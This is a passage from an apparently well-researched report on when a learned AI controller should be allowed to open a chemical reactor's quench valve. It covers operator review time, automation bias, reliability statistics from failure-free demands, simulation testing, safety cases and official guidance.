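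For the quench, approval is useful only if the operator can finish reviewing the proposal while a quench would still work. Let T be the batch temperature in °C when the controller proposes the quench, and w the fastest rate at which the batch could warm, in °C per second. As before, a quench works up to 135 °C and the valve takes five seconds to open. If calculation and transport take another second, the operator has

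(135 − T)/w − 6 seconds

| Fastest warming | Time to review a proposal at 110 °C | Time to review a proposal at 120 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C per second | 244 seconds | 144 seconds |
| 0.5 °C per second | 44 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 1 °C per second | 19 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 °C per second | 6.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

If the operator needs a minute to compare the thermometers and test the cooling, approval is practical only in the first row. In the other rows, the operator could still press the approval button, but would not have checked anything first.

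Decision support can shorten decisions somewhat. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a nuclear-plant experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system cut decision time by 25%. The same reduction here would bring a minute down to 45 seconds, which is still too long for the case in the second row.

The benefit of AI support may also be smallest in the hardest emergencies. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and another also had an AI system that detected faults and recommended steps. The AI group reacted faster to two simpler faults. In the third scenario, which was the closest to a runaway, participants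 had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. There the AI made no significant difference to reaction time or error rate, although with only 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that a future version of such a system could take control when the operator is overloaded or likely to fail, and ask the operator to approve an automated recovery. The request would then arrive when the operator is least able to judge it.

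### Deference and the power to refuse

An operator who has enough time to review an action may still not review it properly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A control room can easily make refusing an action harder than approving it, for example by requiring one click to approve a quench but a written reason to refuse it.

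Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Plant operators know their process and have a stake in the result, so they may do better than volunteers, but the radiologists were also experts.

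An operator can also reject good advice. In an experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres in 75.3% of trials when the advice was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. They could partly tell the difference, but they rejected about a quarter of the correct advice.

Refusing a correct proposal could cause large losses at the reactor. Suppose, as before, that 25 of 100 proposed quenches result from a faulty thermometer and the other 75 respond to real runaways. An operator with the acceptance rates from the manoeuvre experiment would refuse about 11 of the wrong proposals, saving 11 batches, but would also refuse about 19 of the right ones. If nothing else opened the valve, the added loss would be about 900 units. Even an operator who caught every wrong proposal would do more harm than good by refusing more than 0.7% of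 the right ones.

An independent trip at 120 °C greatly reduces this loss. If the trip saves the vessel in 99% of the cases where the operator wrongly refuses, those refusals add only about 9 units, slightly less than the value of the 11 batches saved. Operator approval is therefore much easier to justify for early quenches, with the trip as a backup, than as the last barrier before a runaway.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists conditions for an effective review. The paper is about software security, but most of the list applies to a control room:

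- The reviewer can do the task unaided and has enough time.
- The reviewer sees the evidence and the machine's uncertainty, and records a judgement before seeing its recommendation.
- Supervisors test the reviewer with deliberate errors. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not really reviewing.
- The reviewer has a means of stopping the system that staff have tested.

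Reactor operators would need to see each thermometer reading separately, along with the pressure, the coolant flow and the time left. Practice with deliberate errors should take place in a simulator, because approving a false quench on the real plant would ruin a batch. Staff also need to know that they can refuse without calling a manager, because a call like those at Yokkaichi could use up all the time available.

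### Rules for assigning approval

Ghanem assigns approval based on five properties of an action: the consequences if it is wrong, its reversibility, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence its inputs. The first four lead to conflicting approval decisions for the quench.

| Property | Simple rule | Result for the quench |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A person approves actions that could do severe harm | Unclear: a wrong quench costs 1 unit, but wrongly withholding one can cost 50 |
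| Reversibility | A person approves actions that nobody can undo | A person decides |
| Time pressure | The machine acts if there is no time for a review | The machine decides in a fast runaway |
| Verifiability | The machine may act if an independent check exists | Depends on whether the instruments could share a fault |

Ghanem combines the properties into levels of autonomy. A person must approve an irreversible action if there is time for an informed review, as in a slow runaway. For urgent actions, an accountable person can set in advance an "envelope", or range of actions, that the machine may take by itself.

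The paper defines the envelope inconsistently. Its text limits the envelope to reversible actions and states that an urgent action outside it should not be available to the machine, which excludes the quench. But its table of conditions also allows an urgent action, reversible or not, if a good independent check exists. Under that rule, the learned controller could quench in a fast runaway.

The second version suits the reactor better because leaving the valve shut during a runaway is also irreversible. Limiting the envelope to reversible actions makes sense when doing nothing is safe. For this reactor, the first version would be acceptable only if the conventional trip could handle every fast runaway.

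### Approval in advance

Approval in advance resolves the conflict between irreversibility and speed by separating the person's decision from the emergency. A plant manager, advised by process engineers, would approve a statement such as this one:

- The controller may open the quench valve between 110 and 120 °C if the coolant pump has stopped.
- Both thermometers and the pressure gauge must agree to within their known errors.
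- The controller must have made the decision within the last two seconds.

At 110 °C with the pump stopped, the batch may warm by 2 °C per second, which leaves an operator 6.5 seconds to consider a question that the manager can consider for days. The controller that operates the valve would check the conditions in the same scan that opens it. If a condition failed, the system would alert the operator, and the trip would still open the valve at 120 °C.

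This supports claim 5 better than a hurried click does, because a named person has examined the conditions and accepted the losses. It also gives the final check for claim 4 definite conditions to test. But it does not show that the conditions are right. In this example, the trip alone would get the quench into the batch by 130 °C if every part worked as specified. Acting at 110 °C adds 10 °C of margin for a slow valve or a thermometer that reads low, but it loses some batches that would have recovered, as the predictive filter's lower threshold does.

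Like a command, an advance approval can go out of date, but over months rather than milliseconds. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that organisations should record the assumptions behind any authority they delegate to software and track when those assumptions stop being valid. The quench approval could lapse if the valve fails a timing test, the company changes its raw material or engineers retrain the controller. Until the manager approves a new set of conditions, the system would send early quench proposals to an operator when there is time for a review and otherwise leave the quench to the trip.

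## Tests, operating records and the safety case

A manager who approves early quenches in advance will want to know how often the learned controller would get one wrong. The manager can learn part of this from tests and operating records, but how much depends on how often the plant needs the action, which for a reactor's quench valve may be once in ten years.

### What a clean record shows

Engineers call an occasion on which a protective function must act a demand. For the quench valve, a demand is a real runaway, and the controller fails if it does not open the valve in time. Suppose it fails with the same probability f on every demand and the demands are independent. The probability of n demands in a row without a failure is then (1 − f)ⁿ. A company with such a record can rule out, with 95% confidence, any f that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The upper limit on f is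 the solution of

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. After 300 runaways without a failure, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 0.016. Before the first runaway, the record sets no limit at all.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. An annex to the standard lists how many failure-free demands existing software needs to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint the list. The last column below converts the numbers of demands to operating time, assuming one runaway per reactor every ten years.

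| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Reactor-years, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 | 3,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3,000,000 |

The annex is advisory and cautious, because 300 demands without a failure put f at the better end of the SIL 1 band, and about 30 would be enough to put f below 0.1. But one reactor would take 300 years to have even 30 runaways, and a company with 20 identical reactors would take 150 years to have 300.

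Researchers recognised this problem long before anyone proposed learned controllers for plants. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would expect to wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

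Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. Stronger confidence has to come from prior knowledge, which in most engineering comes partly from safety margins. For example, a vessel built for 15 bar can be trusted at 10 because stress on steel rises smoothly with pressure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable measure of stress, since it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs that nobody expected.

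A vendor's past successes give only limited assurance about its next project. Under the same assumption of initial ignorance, if all n past projects succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful installations, the eleventh would have an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%, provided that the new plant resembles the old ones.

### Missed runaways and needless quenches

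A learned controller can also fail by quenching a healthy batch, and operating experience measures this error much faster than it measures missed runaways. Suppose the reactor makes 1,000 batches a year and one in 10,000 runs away. A year without a needless quench would show, with 95% confidence, that the controller needlessly quenches at most 0.3% of batches. But that year would probably include no runaways, and so no evidence of whether the controller misses them. Even a controller that never opened the valve would have about a 90% chance of finishing its first year without an error.

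The company can collect evidence on needless quenches without losing any batches by running the controller in shadow mode. The software then receives live readings and records its proposals but has no connection to the valve. Because the batch carries on, its outcome shows whether each proposed quench was necessary, unless an operator intervenes.

Joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in operational technology advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. For the reactor, a controller that needlessly quenched only 0.5% of batches would still ruin about 50 healthy batches for each real runaway. With the same illustrative losses as before, the ruined batches would be a loss of 50 units, while quenching the runaway would save 49. If the reactor had no other protection, the controller would do more harm than good at any needless-quench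 rate above 0.49%. Showing that the rate was below this figure would take about 610 batches in shadow mode without a needless proposal to quench, or roughly seven months of the reactor's operation.

### Conditions on the record

These calculations assume that f stays the same from one demand to the next. Daniels and Tudor argue that this is rarely true of software. In one of their examples, a program's counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535 and causes a wrong output, so the program works 65,535 times in a row and then fails. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

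Even where the assumption is reasonable, Daniels and Tudor list further conditions. The software version, hardware and operating conditions must match those in the test, and somebody must reliably notice and record failures. Any change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can show that the earlier data still apply. They conclude that such statistics usually make software look more reliable than it is, and that developers should provide other evidence of safety before it enters service.

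IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about software, while the aviation standard DO-178C states that the available methods do not give results that deserve confidence. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) defend the use of probabilities. They argue that uncertainty about whether a system is safe is unavoidable, and that probability is the natural way to reason about it. They consider a calculation useful even when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak.

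Both positions imply that 3/n is the best figure a clean record can support. The conditions are especially hard to meet with a learned controller. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues retrained every day, so under a strict rule its record would have restarted daily. Freezing the controller would preserve the record only while the plant and its raw materials stayed the same. A company can reduce the problem by retraining rarely and repeating a fixed set of tests each time.

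Correcting a controller after each failure also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control program whose developers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that appear often are found first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Retraining carries a similar risk, because it can change the controller's behaviour in conditions unrelated to the failure.

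### Simulated runaways

A simulator can produce more runaways overnight than a company's reactors will ever have. Butler and Finelli accepted such accelerated testing in principle for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing shrank to 16 days. They saw little use for it in aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. A quench function seems a much better candidate. At one second each, 30,000 simulated runaways take just over eight hours.

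Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They warned that other doubts then become more important, particularly about the test harness, the software that feeds inputs to the program, and the oracle, which decides whether each response was correct. For the reactor, the most serious doubt is whether the simulator includes every cause of a runaway. Let w be the share of real runaways with causes that the simulator leaves out, such as contaminated raw material, and suppose that in the worst case the controller fails on all of them. After n clean tests, the limit on f is then

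w + (1 − w) × 3/n

| Simulated runaways without a failure | Limit on f if w = 0 | Limit on f if w = 1% | Limit on f if w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If w is 5%, increasing the number of tests a hundredfold lowers the limit only from 6% to 5%. The company would learn more by studying past incidents and testing contaminated samples in a laboratory, and could then add the causes it finds to the simulator. It still could not measure w precisely, because showing statistically that w is below 1% would require about 300 real runaways and a simulator that reproduced all of them, which brings back the original problem. The figure for w is so far a judgement by people who know the chemistry, and the company should present it as one in the safety argument.

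A large number of simulated runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 30,000 runs are small variations on one pump failure, they provide a lot of evidence about that failure but little about a stopped stirrer. The formula is valid only if engineers draw the runs at random from the conditions the plant will meet, with realistic frequencies.

In simulation, engineers can run the same batch twice, once with the quench and once without it, and compare the outcomes. Plant records cannot provide this comparison. With it, engineers can count both needless and missed quenches and measure how the balance between them changes as they adjust the controller.

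### Records from working plants

The distillation column at Yokkaichi provides evidence from real operation. The first long trial took place while the chemical company JSR owned the plant. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) reports that the controller kept the product within its quality requirements and the liquid at a suitable level, while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa and the plant's new owner reported that the controller had run the column for almost a year by the time it was formally adopted in March 2023.

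These accounts all go back to the companies. The trade magazines repeated an announcement, and Yokogawa sponsored a later article, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. According to Yokogawa, the trial was also part of a safety-technology project subsidized by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The articles do not independently confirm the results, though the results may still be accurate, and the plant's decision to keep the controller suggests that its managers were satisfied.

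If the 840 hours contained no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate was 3/840 per hour, or about one failure every 12 days. An observer with no other knowledge would have given the controller an even chance of running another 35 days without a failure and about a 9% chance of running another full year. The engineers could reasonably expect much better because they had simulator tests and knew their column well, but 35 days of operation were too few to justify that confidence on their own. A further year of operation strengthens the record considerably if the software stayed the same.

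The record also contains no demands involving irreversible actions, because no published account mentions the controller taking one. The controller made frequent adjustments to two valves and could usually correct a poor one a little later. Published accounts of DeepThermal and the cooling controller do not mention any irreversible actions either, and the violations on the engine test bench did no lasting damage.

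A company that wants to use another plant's operating record as safety evidence needs to know more than the hours of operation. It also needs to know how many emergencies occurred, how often the controller proposed or took an irreversible action, how often staff overruled it, and which software version was running. An 840-hour record with two real emergencies is more useful for this purpose than a ten-year record with none.

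### Building a safety case

No single test can show that a learned controller is safe, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. They start with a claim about the whole system and break it down into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, a calculation or a record. Many draw the result in the Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for the claims, the reasoning that connects them and the context in which they apply. A reviewer can then see which claims lack evidence.

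*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sets out such an argument for systems that keep learning in use. Its top claim, G1, is that the system is acceptably safe. This claim depends on a definition of "acceptably safe", a description of the system and its environment, and who could be affected. The table applies the four claims that support G1 to the quench example, which is not in the paper.

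| Claim | What it requires | Possible evidence for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The system is in a safe configuration | Test results for the installed version; current checks on the thermometers |
| G3 | When it learns and changes, it adds no new dangerous behaviour | The retrained version repeats all earlier tests before it goes live |
| G4 | If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state | Timing tests of the handover to conventional control |
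| G5 | The fail-safe state is itself safe | Studies of how conventional control and the trip handle the batch |

Bragg and Habli present this as an outline and leave the evidence to later work. For the reactor, G4 and G5 are the hardest claims to support, because no single fail-safe state suits every batch. At 80 °C, the learned controller can shut the valve and hand over to conventional control. At 125 °C in a fast runaway, doing so would be disastrous, and a quench would be right. Bragg and Habli mention a similar difficulty with a self-driving car, which may be safer keeping control until it has slowed enough for a driver to take over. The reactor's safety case therefore has to state the latest point at which the controller may hand over, and what happens to the valve after that.

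They also recommend watching for leading indicators, signs that the system is moving towards danger before any accident happens. For the reactor, these could include a growing gap between predicted and measured temperatures, a slower quench valve in routine tests, or a rise in the number of proposals the shield blocks. Engineers can measure these during the years when no runaway occurs, but an indicator is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what value should lead to action.

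Bragg and Habli also suggest that a system might produce and update its own safety argument and evidence as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious". This proposal is harder to accept for irreversible actions. If the controller has no variable for contaminated raw material, a safety argument that it generates from the same model will probably leave out contamination too. But a fixed document becomes outdated when the controller changes, so software could reasonably update the evidence, such as the latest valve timings, while people who did not build the controller review the argument.

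Another worry is that limits on learning may stop a system from finding out what is safe by making mistakes, as a child does by touching something hot. A reactor's controller can learn this way only in a simulator.

Breaking a claim into parts makes gaps easier to find, but uncertainty adds up across the parts. Suppose the case for a quench rests on five claims and the company is 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%, so confidence in the whole case could be as low as 75%. To reach 95% overall by this method, the company needs 99% confidence in each claim. For a claim that f is below 0.01, this raises the number of clean demands required from 300 to 460.

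Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that developers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. In 2011, they wrote that they would now put more emphasis on stating how much confidence each claim deserves. They were also astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a system's reliability. Good practice makes faults less likely, but a company cannot calculate a failure probability from a list of completed procedures.

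*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists the combination of evidence and certification over a system's whole life among the open challenges. The paper is mainly about large models in vehicles and robots, but its central point also applies to plants: a model's good benchmark results do not establish that the complete system behaves safely. It recommends written contracts between components. In the reactor, such a contract could require the state estimator to report the temperature with its possible error, or to report that the temperature is unknown when the thermometers disagree. The learned controller would then have to be tested with "unknown" as an input.

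Zheng and colleagues also favour Simplex, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. This works well when the simpler controller can keep the system safe without losing anything important. In the reactor's last minute, switching may mean quenching the reaction, so it needs the same justification as any other decision to quench.

### What official guidance asks for

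The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most relevant official advice for plant operators, although it has no legal force. It covers much of the same material as a safety case, but as recommended practices. The agencies state that humans remain responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use.

The agencies recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic, non-production systems that include real hardware, and moving the AI system into production for further testing only after sufficient testing elsewhere. They do not say how much testing is sufficient. For an action demanded once every ten years, that is the question the company most needs to answer, and the calculations above suggest that the company will have to rely heavily on simulation and on evidence about the simulator.

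CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They urge caution with systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest adding points at which a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. This is good advice for problems that escalate slowly, but when a problem escalates faster than a person can respond, the only workable form of human oversight is approval before the controller acts.

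The agencies are firmer about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because such models can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, which applies to a controller trained by reinforcement learning on plant data even though it does not fail in quite the same way.

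The agencies' advice on failure is the most useful for the quench. They ask operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI system, and to add its new failure states to existing safety procedures. The reactor's procedures would therefore have to cover a learned controller that opens the valve without cause, stops responding, or keeps proposing quenches after staff have rejected them. The agencies also recommend logging the AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from those of operators and other machines.

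The guidance offers little help to a company that looks for a certificate instead. The agencies observe that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. The standards they name deal with cyber security, so even full compliance would not show whether the controller should open the valve.

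### Whether an independent trip is enough

Many engineers would answer all of these concerns by pointing to the safety instrumented system. If an independent trip protects the vessel, they argue, the learned controller can make mistakes without hurting anyone, and nobody needs 300 runaways' worth of evidence about it. The argument is strong because engineers can test a trip's parts separately. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a simple formula for a component's average probability of failure on demand:

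λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. A hidden fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. If the reactor's trip develops a dangerous fault at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test it annually, its probability of failure is 0.01. Testing twice a year would halve that probability. If a runaway occurs once every ten years, the annually tested trip would fail to prevent a burst about once in 1,000 reactor-years.

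The formula holds only for low demand, which HSE defines as demands that come at most once a year and at most twice as often as tests. A learned controller could break that condition. If it also set the coolant flow and its mistakes caused two runaways a year, the trip would face 20 times as many demands, and bursts would occur about once in 50 years even if the trip's failure probability stayed at 0.01. The company therefore still needs evidence about the controller, but it can collect that evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the controller causes fewer than one runaway in ten years, it needs 30 reactor-years without a runaway, compared with 3,000 for the quench.

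Independence also takes more than a separate box and separate wiring. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than they had expected. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. In the reactor, a contaminated batch that runs away at 110 °C is difficult for both the trip and the learned controller. Suppose each misses 1% of runaways. If their failures were independent, both would miss one runaway in 10,000. If half of each one's misses come from the same contaminated batches, both miss at least one in 200, or 50 times as many. They also share the quench valve, and if it sticks, neither can stop the reaction.

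Under these conditions, the argument works well for a learned controller that adjusts the coolant, but it is much weaker for one that can open the quench valve. The trip protects the vessel if the controller misses a needed quench, but it does not protect the batch from a needless one. If the controller quenches a healthy batch at 90 °C, the temperature and pressure fall and every reading stays within its safe limits, so the trip does not activate. Even if it did, it could not restore the batch.

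A good trip weakens the case for letting the learned controller quench. Suppose the trip saves the vessel in 99% of runaways. A runaway then costs 1 unit for the batch and, on average, 0.5 units for the vessel. A controller that always quenched in time would still lose the batch, so it would save only the 0.5 units, and runaways happen once in 10,000 batches. It would therefore be worth having only if it ruined fewer than one healthy batch in 20,000, compared with about one in 200 without the trip. To show with 95% confidence that it met the stricter limit, the company would need 60,000 batches without a needless quench, which would take one reactor 60 years.

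If contamination makes the trip miss 10% of runaways and the learned controller catches them all, the limit rises to one needless quench in 2,000 batches, and six reactor-years of clean records would be enough. The best reason for giving the controller access to the valve is therefore that it recognises emergencies a fixed threshold would miss. However, these emergencies have the least data, and a company might deal with them more cheaply by testing its raw material.

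If the company still wants the controller to quench, it can limit the possible loss without waiting for decades of records. It could disconnect the controller from the valve after any quench that engineers cannot trace to a real fault in the batch, and return it to giving advice until they have reviewed the quench. The trip would still protect the vessel in the meantime. This follows the agencies' advice to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, and it would normally limit the loss from a bad controller to one batch per review.
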